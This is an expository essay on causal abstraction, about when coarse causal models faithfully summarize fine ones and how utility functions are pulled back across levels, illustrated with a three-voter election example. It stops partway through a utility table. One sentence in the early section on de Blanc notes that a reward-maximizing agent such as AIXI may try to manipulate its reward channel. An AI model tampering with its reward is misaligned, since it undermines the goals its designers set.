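# Causal abstraction as a way to relate values across levels of description

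## Causal models and the problem of values stated at a coarse level

Causal abstraction is a family of mathematical definitions that specify when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed model of the same system. For instance, a political scientist may describe an election voter by voter or as a contest among a few large groups, and the definitions give a test for whether the group description preserves the causes and effects in the voter-level one.

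The same definitions are relevant to a problem about values. People care about things such as their health, the result of a vote, or whether a friend is happy. A detailed enough model of the world may contain none of these, only cells, marks on ballots, or particles. Someone who adopts this model still has the same goals and needs a way to tell which arrangements of cells or particles would meet them.

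### An agent that changes its model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes the problem for artificial agents. An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions using an ontology, the objects and states with which it models its environment. Its goal is a utility function that assigns higher numbers to better states. If the agent adopts a more accurate ontology, the utility function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan toward its goals. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to state because temperature depends on the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not refer to them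 at all.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever ontology it uses. Marcus Hutter's idealized agent AIXI works this way, maximizing the reward it receives through an input channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's designers care about its effects on the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

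De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function and looking for a map from new states to old ones, so that each new state takes its value from its old counterpart. His test case is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let each model reproduce the other's predictions about moves and sensor readings as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the two ends corresponded to the two old ends, the second and fourth cells to the old second and third, and the middle cell to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gave the rightmost cell a utility of 1 and the others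 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

### Causal models and interventions

De Blanc's models are lists of states with probabilities of moving between them. A causal model has more structure because it breaks each state into variables and relates them with equations. Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) follows the usual practice of dividing these variables into exogenous and endogenous ones. Exogenous variables stand for outside factors whose values are given. Endogenous variables are internal to the model, and an equation determines the value of each from the values of other variables.

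The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The outside factors are whether the gas is connected, the knob setting, whether the igniter is pressed and whether there is meat on the grill. The gas level is the product of the first two, the flame is the gas level times the igniter, and how well the meat cooks is the flame times the presence of meat. With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat in place, the flame is 3 and the meat is well done.

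An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values from outside the model and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose someone sets the flame to 1 with kerosene and a match instead of the knob. The equation "flame = 1" then replaces the flame's original equation. The meat comes out rare because its equation still holds, but the knob stays at 3 because an intervention changes a variable's effects and not its causes.

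In symbols, a causal model is M = (E, V, R, F). Here E is the set of outside variables, V is the set of internal variables, R gives the possible values of each, and F contains one function for each internal variable. A context e is an assignment of values to all the outside variables. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, each context produces exactly one state of the internal variables, M(e). Uncertainty comes in as a probability distribution P over contexts, and the probability of a state v is the total probability of the contexts that produce it. To intervene by setting X to x is to replace the equation for X with the constant x, which yields a new model, M[X ← x]. The notation for the resulting probabilities comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

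P(v | do(X = x)) = the total probability of the contexts e for which M[X ← x](e) = v.

Beckers and Halpern also give each model a set of allowed interventions, the ones somebody cares about, perhaps because that person controls the variables involved. Which interventions are allowed strongly affects whether one model counts as an abstraction of another.

### Utility over the variables of a model

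A utility function U assigns a number to each complete state of the variables. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each state would be if the agent took the action. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, treats the action as an intervention, which gives

EU(x) = Σ P(y | do(X = x)) U(y), summing over all outcomes y.

The same quantity is a sum over contexts, Σ P(e) U(M[X ← x](e)), which averages the utility of the intervention's outcome over the possible settings e of the outside factors, weighted by their probabilities.

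Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, work backward from a person's preferences among interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, then borrow." They show that if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there exist a causal model, a probability on contexts and a utility on full settings of the variables such that the person prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. They also characterize when the causal model is unique. So a person's choices can reveal causal beliefs as well as desires, and an observer must get the causal beliefs right to infer the desires.

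*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats utility as a function of the model's variables rather than as another variable with arrows running into it. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility were a separate variable, the two would be logically related in a way that no intervention could change, but a causal model assumes that each variable's mechanism can be altered independently of the others. Utility is therefore a way of evaluating states rather than part of what happens in them.

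### Three voters and an advertisement

Beckers and Halpern use an example in which 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign has aired none, one or both of two advertisements. A smaller version with three voters and one advertisement is enough to show how the same vote can be described at several levels of detail.

Let A be 1 if the advertisement runs and 0 if it does not, and let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the three votes, with 1 for a vote in favor. The outside factors are the voters' dispositions. Each voter is, independently, a firm supporter with probability 0.4, a firm opponent with probability 0.4, or persuadable with probability 0.2. The equation for each vote is that Xᵢ = 1 if the voter is a supporter, or is persuadable and A = 1. Each person therefore votes in favor with probability 0.4 without the advertisement and 0.6 with it. (Other dispositions would give the same two numbers.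 If 60% of voters were persuadable and the other 40% were contrarians who vote in favor only when there is no advertisement, the probabilities would again be 0.4 and 0.6, and so would everything computed from them below.)

The proposal passes with two votes or more. Write p for the probability that any one person votes in favor. There are three ways to get exactly two votes, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way to get all three, with probability p³. The chance of passing is therefore

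3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.4 this comes to 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352. With p = 0.6 it comes to 1.08 − 0.432 = 0.648.

This model, with its three separate votes, is the fine model. One coarser description keeps only the number of votes in favor, and another keeps only whether the proposal passed or failed.

| Votes in favor | Voting patterns (X₁X₂X₃) | Result | Probability without the advertisement | Probability with it |
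|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | fail | 0.216 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | fail | 0.432 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | pass | 0.288 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 111 | pass | 0.064 | 0.216 |

Suppose the campaign values a pass at 10 and a failure at 0, and running the advertisement subtracts 2 from that value. Running the advertisement has an expected utility of 10 × 0.648 − 2 = 4.48, and not running it has an expected utility of 3.52, so the campaign should run it. The campaign gets the same answer whether it calculates over the eight voting patterns, the four counts or the two results, so the two-valued description loses no information that matters for this goal and this choice.

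Other people may value different things about the same vote. A party organizer who wants a show of strength might value each vote in favor at 1. The advertisement raises the expected number of votes in favor from 1.2 to 1.8, which the organizer can work out from the counts but not from pass or fail alone, because a pass may mean two votes or three. The sister of the third voter may want only that he vote in favor. Her goal can't be stated in terms of either the count or the result, because two votes in favor may or may not include his.

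### Why prediction alone is not enough

A coarse model could forecast perfectly well and still be useless to someone with a goal. Imagine that the same campaign works in two kinds of town. Ordinary towns are like the one above. In hostile towns, each person votes in favor with probability 0.1 without the advertisement and 0.3 with it, so the proposal passes with probability 0.028 or 0.216. The campaign spends its money only where it is in trouble, so it advertises only in hostile towns. In the records, proposals pass 21.6% of the time where the advertisement ran and 35.2% of the time where it did not. These rates are exactly right as forecasts, but a campaign that stopped advertising because of them would cut its chances in hostile towns from 21.6% to 2.8%.

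Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) opens with a real case of this kind, a letter from TIAA, an insurer of college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders lived longer on average than customers of commercial insurers, but that it would not be true to tell Cartwright that owning a policy would make her live longer. She argues that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies depends on causal laws, and that laws about which things occur together cannot account for it. Pearl points out that an agent who put ordinary conditional probabilities into the expected utility formula would avoid the doctor to lower the chance of being seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

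The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on causal models works through one such case. A woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. She gains 1 unit of utility from a banana and loses 20 from a migraine. She gets a migraine on about 65% of days when she eats a banana and 12% of days when she doesn't. Calculated from these conditional probabilities, the expected utility is about −12 for eating a banana and −2.4 for abstaining. But bananas do not cause her migraines, so if she intervenes on whether she eats one, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The expected utility is then −4.2 for eating the banana and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat it.

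Not every philosopher accepts the causal formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry describes the main case against it, Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Under the causal theory, the agent should take both boxes because the choice cannot change their contents, yet people who take one box end up richer. This disagreement affects fewer ordinary choices than it may seem to. If Cheryl knows that she is intervening, she no longer believes that her deficiency leads her to eat the banana, so the correlation disappears from her own probabilities and under both theories she should eat it.

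To pursue a goal, an agent needs a model that correctly predicts what would happen under each intervention it might choose. Causal models, and definitions of abstraction that refer to interventions, are therefore better suited than purely statistical summaries to translating values between levels of description.

### Prediction and valuation

A map between models can get the interventions right and still leave open how to translate values. De Blanc searched for a map between corridors by comparing only predictions, without considering the agent's goal. This did no harm when the goal was to stand at the right end. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of its four cells, the same map would give the fourth of the five new cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5. Whether the middle cell should get 0.5 depends on what the agent's designers wanted from the third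 cell, which can't be determined from agreement about moves and sensor readings.

The same problem arises with the vote. Suppose a finer model records why each person voted as they did, and in some of the patterns that pass the proposal, someone bribed the third voter. The bribe may change nothing that happens afterward, so pass or fail still predicts every later event correctly. But a person who assigned 10 to "pass" without thinking of bribery may not want to assign 10 to those states.

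A finer model can also change values by adding effects. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, argues that causal beliefs often should shape a person's utility function, contrary to the common view that it merely records whatever preferences they happen to have. The value of taking a headache pill depends on whether one has a headache, but only because one believes that the pill works. Someone who learns that it does nothing should stop considering the headache when valuing the pill. A person may also value drinking orange juice without regard to the medicine they are taking, until they learn that the two together produce a nasty side effect. The old model may have been right about every variable it contained, but it left out the side effect, which the person cared about.

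Whenever an agent with goals in a coarse model adopts a finer one, it therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the coarse model still correctly predicts the effects of the interventions open to the agent. The second is whether the value each fine state takes from its coarse description is still right for that state.

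## When one causal model abstracts another

So far, the three-voter example has one causal model, the fine one, and two coarser descriptions of its outcomes. To ask whether a coarser description preserves causes and effects, we have to turn it into a causal model with its own equations.

Let N be the number of votes in favor, and let A be 1 if the advertisement runs. With s firm supporters and q persuadable voters, N = s + qA. This equation, with s and q as outside factors, gives the count model. The result model consists of A and R, where R is 1 if the proposal passes. Its outside factor is the type of electorate: some electorates pass the proposal whether or not the advertisement runs (probability 0.352), some pass it only if the advertisement runs (0.296), and the rest reject it either way (0.352). The fine model and both coarse ones have a further outside factor, the campaign's default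 plan, which fixes A unless someone intervenes.

Both coarse models look like faithful summaries of the fine one. Researchers have proposed several definitions of "faithful," and only one of the two models meets the stricter ones.

### Exact transformations

The later definitions build on the one in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which uses two maps. The abstraction map τ (tau) sends each state of the fine model to a state of the coarse model. For the count model, it sends the patterns 110, 101 and 011 to N = 2 and leaves A unchanged. The intervention map ω (omega) sends each allowed intervention on the fine model to an intervention on the coarse one. Here it sends "run the advertisement" to "run the advertisement."

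Write L for the fine (low-level) model and H for the coarse (high-level) model. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every allowed intervention i on L and every coarse state w,

P_H(w | do(ω(i))) = Σ P_L(v | do(i)), summing over all fine states v with τ(v) = w.

Intervening and then coarsening must give the same distribution as coarsening and then intervening. Suppose the campaign runs the advertisement. In the fine model, the three patterns with two votes in favor have a total probability of 0.432, so N = 2 has that probability after coarsening. In the count model, the advertisement makes N equal to s + q. Each person is a supporter or persuadable with probability 0.6, so N = 2 again has probability 0.432.

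The definition also requires every coarse intervention to be the image under ω of at least one fine intervention. In addition, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention extends another, its coarse image must extend the other's coarse image.

Rubenstein and colleagues show why order matters using coarse models that keep only the sum of two quantities, X₁ and X₂. Suppose X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both to 0 makes the sum 0. In the fine model, someone who has set X₂ to 0 can go on to set X₁ to 0 as well. In the coarse model, setting the sum to 1 conflicts with setting it to 0. All the distributions match, but someone planning a sequence of actions in the coarse model would wrongly conclude that the second step is impossible. In another of their examples, X₂ always equals −X₁, so the sum stays at 0 until someone sets X₂ to 0.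 Without the order condition, ω could match doing nothing in the fine model with setting the sum to 0 in the coarse one, and match setting X₂ to 0 in the fine model with doing nothing in the coarse one.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several common simplifications are exact. One may drop variables that have no effects within the model, or variables that no allowed intervention acts on. One may also replace a process that settles over time with a model of its settled values, if each allowed intervention holds its variables fixed throughout.

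Averaging works under a condition. Suppose each of m effects is a weighted sum of n causes plus noise, and every cause has the same total weight a across the effects. The sum of the effects is then a times the sum of the causes, plus noise, so

average effect = (an/m) × average cause + average noise.

With two causes and two effects, each unit of one cause might add 1 to the first effect and 2 to the second, while each unit of the other cause adds 3 and 0. Each cause has a total weight of 3, so raising the average cause by 1 raises the average effect by 3, however the increase is split between the causes. This result allows only interventions that set all the causes, all the effects, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that none of their examples would remain exact with a larger set of interventions.

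Exact transformations also compose. If the count model is an exact transformation of the fine model, and the result model is an exact transformation of the count model, then the result model is an exact transformation of the fine model. A modeler can therefore go from a detailed model to a coarse one in steps, as long as each step covers the same interventions as the one before.

### Agreement that depends on the distribution

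Beckers and Halpern object that an exact transformation can hold between unrelated models. Any two causal models are exact transformations of each other if each gives probability 1 to a single context and allows only the empty intervention, which changes nothing. For example, if the gas grill is certain to be lit with the meat well done, and all three voters are certain to be firm supporters in a town with no advertisement, we can map every state of the grill to three votes in favor without an advertisement, and every state of the vote to the lit grill with the meat well done. These maps make each model an exact transformation of the other.

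A less artificial case is a count model of the population of persuadable voters and contrarians mentioned earlier. If c of the three voters are contrarians, N is c without the advertisement and 3 − c with it. The counts have the same probabilities as in the original example, so this count model is an exact transformation of the fine model with firm supporters and opponents.

But the two models differ on what would have happened in a particular town. Suppose the proposal passed without the advertisement. In the model with firm supporters, at least two of them voted for it and would have done so with the advertisement too, so it would still have passed. In the model with contrarians, at least two of them voted for it, and the advertisement would have defeated it. Either model is enough for a campaign that only compares the chances of passing, but an official who has to decide whether the advertisement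 was to blame for a particular defeat needs to know which model is correct.

Beckers and Halpern trace the trouble to the freedom to pick convenient distributions. A coarse model can behave arbitrarily in any context that never leads to a state with positive probability under an allowed intervention. They therefore define a uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution over the fine contexts there be a distribution over the coarse contexts that makes the transformation exact. When the allowed interventions are countable, this is equivalent to a condition on single contexts. There must be a map κ from fine contexts to coarse contexts such that, for every allowed intervention i and every fine context e,

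τ(L[i](e)) = H[ω(i)](κ(e)),

where L[i](e) is the state that L produces in context e after intervention i. The contrarian model fails this test. Three firm supporters cast three votes in favor with or without the advertisement, and no number of contrarians does the same.

The condition does not rule out every case that prompted it. Beckers and Halpern write that neither of their two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other, but under the maps they give, each one is. If τ sends every state of the vote to the lit grill, then any distribution over the voters maps to a grill that is certainly lit, and the grill model can match that by giving its one context probability 1. A requirement they introduce for other reasons, that τ reach every coarse state, does exclude the pair.

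### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

Uniform transformations compose, as exact ones do, but Beckers and Halpern give two more examples in which they relate the wrong models.

One of the examples has two binary variables, which we can think of as a switch and a lamp. In the connected model, the lamp is on exactly when the switch is. In the unconnected model, separate outside factors determine the switch and the lamp, and neither affects the other. The only interventions allowed are setting the switch in the connected model and setting both the switch and the lamp to the same value in the unconnected one. The map τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω pairs setting the switch with setting both. Under these interventions the switch and the lamp match in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. But if the unconnected model is the true one, someone who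 relied on the connected model to get light would flip a switch that does nothing. The problem is that ω translates "flip the switch" into "flip the switch and turn on the lamp" even though τ treats the two models' variables as the same.

The other example takes any model, such as the one of the vote, and adds a variable that affects all the others, perhaps whether the election goes ahead or the government suspends it. When the new variable is 1, all the old equations hold, and when it is 0, anything may happen. The map τ sends each old state to the same state with the new variable at 1. If an outside factor always keeps the variable at 1, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original. The supposed abstraction then contains more detail than the original, including all the states where the new variable is 0, which have no counterpart there.

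Beckers and Halpern solve both problems by requiring τ to reach every coarse state and by deriving ω from τ. To find the coarse counterpart of a fine intervention, they take every fine state in which the intervened variables have the chosen values, including states the equations would never produce, and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain variables have certain values and all the others are free, the counterpart is the intervention that sets those variables to those values, and it is unique. Otherwise, the fine intervention has no counterpart.

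In the three-voter example this procedure gives the following translations.

| Fine intervention | Counts still possible | Counterpart in the count model | Results still possible | Counterpart in the result model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisement | 0, 1, 2, 3 | run the advertisement | fail, pass | run the advertisement |
| Set all three ballots to 110 | 2 | set N to 2 | pass | set R to pass |
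| Set ballot 1 to yes | 1, 2, 3 | none | fail, pass | do nothing |
| Set ballots 1 and 2 to yes | 2, 3 | none | pass | set R to pass |
| Set ballot 1 to yes and ballot 2 to no | 1, 2 | none | fail, pass | do nothing |

Setting ballot 1 to yes rules out a count of 0 and leaves 1, 2 and 3 open. This intervention has no counterpart in the count model, because an intervention on N either fixes it at one number or leaves all four possible. In the result model, both results are still possible, so the procedure matches the intervention with doing nothing.

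H is a τ-abstraction of L if τ maps at least one fine state to each coarse state, some context map κ satisfies the equation above and maps at least one fine context to each coarse context, and the allowed coarse interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed fine ones. The definition no longer involves probabilities, and τ now determines ω. The switch and lamp models are not τ-abstractions of each other, because a τ that leaves states unchanged must also leave interventions unchanged. The condition on κ excludes coarse contexts that no fine context could produce, such as an electorate of firm supporters, opponents and persuadable voters that passes the proposal only if the advertisement does not run.

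The result model is a τ-abstraction of the fine model if the allowed interventions are setting the advertisement, setting all the ballots at once, doing both, and doing neither. Setting two ballots the same way could also be allowed, since two votes decide the result. The relation fails if setting a single ballot is allowed. With no advertisement, setting ballot 1 to yes means the proposal needs only one more vote from the other two people, which raises its chance of passing from 0.352 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. In the result model, this intervention corresponds to doing nothing, so the model would have to give both probabilities for the same case.

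### Strong and constructive abstraction

Whether one model is a τ-abstraction of another still depends on which interventions someone chooses to allow, and allowing only a few makes the test easy to pass. Suppose only the empty intervention is allowed. A model in which the switch controls the lamp and a model in which the lamp controls the switch are then τ-abstractions of each other, because in both models the switch and the lamp are always both on or both off.

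Beckers and Halpern therefore define strong abstraction, in which the modeler no longer chooses the list of interventions. Every possible coarse intervention must be the counterpart of some fine one, and the models must agree about every fine intervention that has a counterpart. The count model meets this definition. One can set N to any number by setting all three ballots, and the fine interventions that would cause trouble, such as setting one ballot, have no counterpart, so the models don't have to agree about them. The result model fails because setting one ballot has the wrong counterpart.

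The same failure occurs in physics. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and coarsen this to its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. After the mass alone is set, any pair of energies is still possible for a suitable velocity and height, so the procedure matches setting the mass with doing nothing. But doubling the mass while velocity and height stay the same doubles both energies. The energy description is a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting all three variables together.

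A coarse model can also fail because its variables cannot be set independently. In another of their examples, a grid of 100 by 100 pixels has one coarse variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and one for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two numbers cannot differ by more than 2,500. Setting a single coarse variable would mean fixing one number while leaving the other entirely free, and no intervention on the pixels does that. The coarse model is a τ-abstraction if it only allows interventions that set both numbers together. Goals can overlap in the same way. A party that wants certain numbers of votes from women and from homeowners cannot treat the two as separate targets, since some voters belong to both groups.

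Constructive abstraction adds that each coarse variable must have its own group of fine variables. In symbols, the fine variables divide into non-overlapping groups Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each coarse variable, plus a possibly empty group of leftovers that the coarse model ignores. The abstraction map then splits into separate parts,

τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)),

where zⱼ stands for the values of the variables in group Zⱼ. The count model is a constructive abstraction with the groups {A} and {X₁, X₂, X₃}. The energy description could not be one, since mass would have to belong to two groups, and neither could the description of the grid by its two halves.

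Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common form in practice. They also conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions.

One consequence of these strict definitions is that a strong abstraction may ignore only variables that have no effect on the ones it keeps. Setting a leftover variable has no effect on which coarse states are possible, so its counterpart in the coarse model is always to do nothing. Suppose the fine model also recorded whether each person saw the advertisement. A coarse model that left this out would not be a strong abstraction, because showing a persuadable voter the advertisement could change the count.

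The other consequence is that constructive abstractions, unlike exact transformations, do not always compose. The count model is a constructive abstraction of the fine model. The result model is a constructive abstraction of the count model, in which the only way to intervene on the votes is to fix N, which also fixes R. Yet the result model is not a strong abstraction of the fine model, and so not a constructive one either. Setting one ballot has no counterpart in the count model, so it can be ignored when abstracting by way of the counts, but it has to be considered when abstracting directly from the ballots to the result. Beckers and Halpern avoid this problem in their election with 99 voters because their coarse model keeps the vote totals of three groups of voters alongside the winner, so setting one ballot has no counterpart there either.

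### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory as a foundation for explaining the internal workings of neural networks. It shows that three operations are enough to build the maps of any constructive abstraction. Marginalization drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge replaces a group of variables with a single variable whose values are all the combinations of the group's values. Value merge then treats several values of a variable as one.

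The fine model has three variables that record whether each person saw the advertisement. Marginalization removes them, so each vote depends directly on A and on the person's disposition. Variable merge replaces the three votes with one variable that has eight values, 000 to 111. Value merge then reduces these eight values to four counts or to two results.

Only the last two operations group fine variables or values together, and of these only value merge discards a distinction among the votes. Whether value merge is harmless depends on the rest of the model. Beckers and Halpern point out that one should not replace several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. If the third voter chaired the committee and had two ballots, the patterns 110 and 101 would have different effects on the decision, so the number of people in favor would no longer determine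 it. The three operations therefore describe the form of a constructive abstraction, but the resulting model still has to predict the effects of interventions correctly.

Geiger and colleagues also use the term "constructive abstraction", but for a weaker condition than Beckers and Halpern do. They compare the two models only under interventions that set whole groups of fine variables, and they leave out interventions on variables that the coarse model drops. This excludes setting a single ballot, so under their definition the result model is a constructive abstraction of the fine model, and so is a coarse model that omits who saw the advertisement. Abstractions also compose under this definition. However, a model can now count as a constructive abstraction even if it fails to match the fine model under an intervention on part of a group. The weaker condition is enough for a campaign that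 can only buy advertising, but someone who can bribe one voter needs the stronger one.

Separate groups can also be too restrictive because a meaningful quantity may be spread over several fine variables that also carry other quantities. Geiger and colleagues allow for this with a broader kind of intervention, which changes a variable's equation in a way that may depend on the old equation. For example, it may fix the tens digit of a number and leave the other digits as the old equation would have set them. Setting the whole number to a constant could not do this. They identify the classes of these interventions that combine as ordinary interventions do, so that order does not matter for different targets and a later intervention on the same target overrides an earlier one. One can then describe the fine model in new variables, here the separate digits, without losing information, and group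 those instead.

### A common framework without a single definition

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate most of these notions in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. They treat a model as a way of answering queries, such as how the outputs depend on the inputs when someone sets a certain variable. One rule covers all the cases. If Q_L is a fine query and Q_H is the corresponding coarse one, then

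τ ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ,

where ∘ means "after." Answering the fine query and then coarsening the answer must give the same result as coarsening the inputs and then answering the coarse query. In the language of category theory, τ is a natural transformation between the two models' ways of answering queries.

The definitions then differ mainly in which queries they include and in which direction they match them. Exact transformations map each specific fine intervention to a coarse one, and many fine interventions may map to the same coarse one. Lorenz and Tull call this an upward abstraction. They treat constructive abstraction as essentially downward. It maps the coarse operation "set N" to the fine operation "set X₁, X₂ and X₃" without specifying values, and the translation of each specific intervention follows from this mapping. They argue that the downward form is more fundamental and that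 most notions of abstraction in the literature have it.

The framework also covers interchange abstraction and counterfactual abstraction. Interchange abstraction considers only interventions that set variables to values the fine model would produce from some other input, which makes it weaker than constructive abstraction and easier to check. Counterfactual abstraction requires the models to agree on what would happen under several interventions in the same context. The contrarian count model would fail this requirement because it wrongly predicts how a town that passed the proposal would have voted with the advertisement.

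Lorenz and Tull add a stricter notion, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each equation of the coarse model must correspond to a part of the fine model. They prove that a constructive abstraction has this property exactly when its groups of variables satisfy a condition on the fine model's causal graph. Roughly, the fine variables in one coarse variable's group may influence another group only through the groups of that other variable's direct causes. Suppose rain makes people fold their ballots, and a coarse model contains the weather, the advertisement and the count. Folding does not change the count, so the weather is not a cause of the count in the coarse model. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction but not a mechanism-level one, because the fine model has a causal path from the weather to the ballots. Beckers and Halpern's election with 99 voters meets the stricter condition.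 Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most useful abstractions meet it.

Although these closely related definitions share a framework, Lorenz and Tull write that there is no consensus about which one suits which situation. Beckers and Halpern had already suggested that some applications call for the weaker ones. The terminology also varies. Lorenz and Tull's "strong causal abstraction" resembles Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction in requiring a match for every way of setting the coarse variables, but it also allows fine interventions that change a variable's equation without fixing its value. All of these definitions require exact agreement, whereas most real summaries agree with the detailed model only approximately.

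## Carrying a utility function from coarse variables to fine ones

An exact transformation ensures that the coarse model gives the right probabilities for coarse outcomes. A campaign that wants the proposal to pass also needs to know how good each fine state is, because it brings about a particular pattern of votes. The natural choice is to give each pattern the value of the result it produces.

### The pullback

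Let U_H be a utility function on coarse states. Its pullback is the utility function on fine states

U_L(v) = U_H(τ(v)).

A fine state has the same value as the coarse state it maps to under the abstraction. If a pass is worth 10, then 110, 101, 011 and 111, which all map to a pass, are each worth 10. De Blanc translated the corridor goal in the same way, except that his map could split a new state between two old ones.

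If the coarse model H is an exact transformation of the fine model L, every allowed intervention has the same expected utility in both. For an allowed fine intervention i,

EU_L(i) = Σ P_L(v | do(i)) U_H(τ(v)), summing over all fine states v

= Σ U_H(w) × [the sum of P_L(v | do(i)) over all v with τ(v) = w], summing over all coarse states w

= Σ U_H(w) P_H(w | do(ω(i))), summing over all coarse states w

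= EU_H(ω(i)).

The first line is the definition of expected utility, with the pullback as the utility function. The second groups the fine states that map to the same coarse state, which we can do because they have the same utility. The third replaces the sum in brackets with the coarse probability, and is the only step that needs an exact transformation. Since the expected utilities are equal, the allowed interventions have the same ranking in both models, with the same differences in expected utility.

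We can check this on the vote. Take the campaign again, with a pass worth 10, and suppose that the advertisement now costs 1 instead of 2. When the advertisement runs, each passing pattern is worth 9 and each failing pattern −1. The three patterns with two votes in favor have probability 0.144 each and 111 has 0.216. The three patterns with one vote have 0.096 each and 000 has 0.064. Summing over the patterns gives

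9 × (3 × 0.144 + 0.216) − (3 × 0.096 + 0.064) = 5.832 − 0.352 = 5.48.

Calculating over the two results gives 10 × 0.648 − 1 = 5.48. Without the advertisement, both methods give 10 × 0.352 = 3.52.

The converse also holds. If the two models agree on expected utility for every coarse utility function under every allowed intervention, they must also agree on the probability of every coarse state. This is because the probability of a coarse state w equals the expected utility of the function that assigns 1 to w and 0 to every other state. So if we don't know in advance which goals a coarse model will serve, we need the distributions to match fully. For one particular goal, less may be enough. A campaign that cares only about passing can use a model that predicts the chance of a pass correctly but gets the vote totals wrong.

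The proof compares each fine intervention with its coarse image, so it covers only coarse interventions that have a fine counterpart. This is one reason to require the intervention map to reach every coarse intervention. Otherwise, the best plan in the coarse model might be one that nobody could carry out.

### Choosing the coarse values separately

The pullback derives the fine utility function from the coarse one. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) shows that if values are instead assigned separately in each model, an exact transformation doesn't guarantee that they agree. The agent in the paper repeatedly chooses one of several actions, sees a reward each time, and has both a fine and a coarse causal model of the problem. Each model has its own reward variable, and the abstraction map relates the two.

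They prove that the best action in the fine model need not map to the best action in the coarse one, even if the abstraction is exact. One of their counterexamples is a symmetric system with two treatments and two outcomes, where the map swaps the labels of both. All the probabilities match, but the map sends the good outcome to the bad one. They note that requiring the map to preserve the order of the rewards would rule this case out.

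Even an order-preserving map can fail, because expected utility depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose one plan is sure to win exactly one vote, while another has equal chances of winning all three or none. An organizer who values each vote at 1 prefers the second plan, by 1.5 to 1. But if the coarse model scores totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes as 0, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, the second plan's expected score falls to 0.7 while the first plan's stays at 1. The first plan now ranks higher, even though the order of the totals and the probabilities are both correct.

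Zennaro and his coauthors also bound how much an action's expected reward in the fine model can differ from that of the corresponding action in the coarse model. The difference is at most the sum of two errors, one from mismatched predictions and one from the map's changes to the rewards. An exact transformation makes the first error zero, and the pullback makes the second zero.

### When a fine utility function fits the coarse model

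So far we have started from a coarse utility function, but often a person already has preferences about fine states and wants to know whether a coarse model can represent them. The answer depends on the fibers of the abstraction map. The fiber of a coarse state is the set of all fine states that the map sends to it, and each of these is a realization of that coarse state. With the advertisement setting held fixed, the fiber of "pass" contains the four patterns 110, 101, 011 and 111.

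A fine utility function is the pullback of a coarse one exactly when it is constant on every fiber of τ. If U_L(v) = U_H(τ(v)), then two fine states with the same image must have the same utility. Conversely, if U_L is constant on every fiber, we can define U_H(w) as the value U_L takes on the fiber of w, and the pullback of U_H is then U_L.

The campaign's utility function passes this test for the result model. A relative of voter 1 might instead value a pass at 10 and also gain 4 if voter 1 is on the winning side, whichever side that is. Leaving out the cost of the advertisement, her utilities are as follows.

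| Result | Voter 1 on the winning side | Voter 1 on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 110, 101, 111 (worth 14) | 011 (worth 10) |
| Fail | 000, 010, 001 (worth 4) | 100 (worth 0) |

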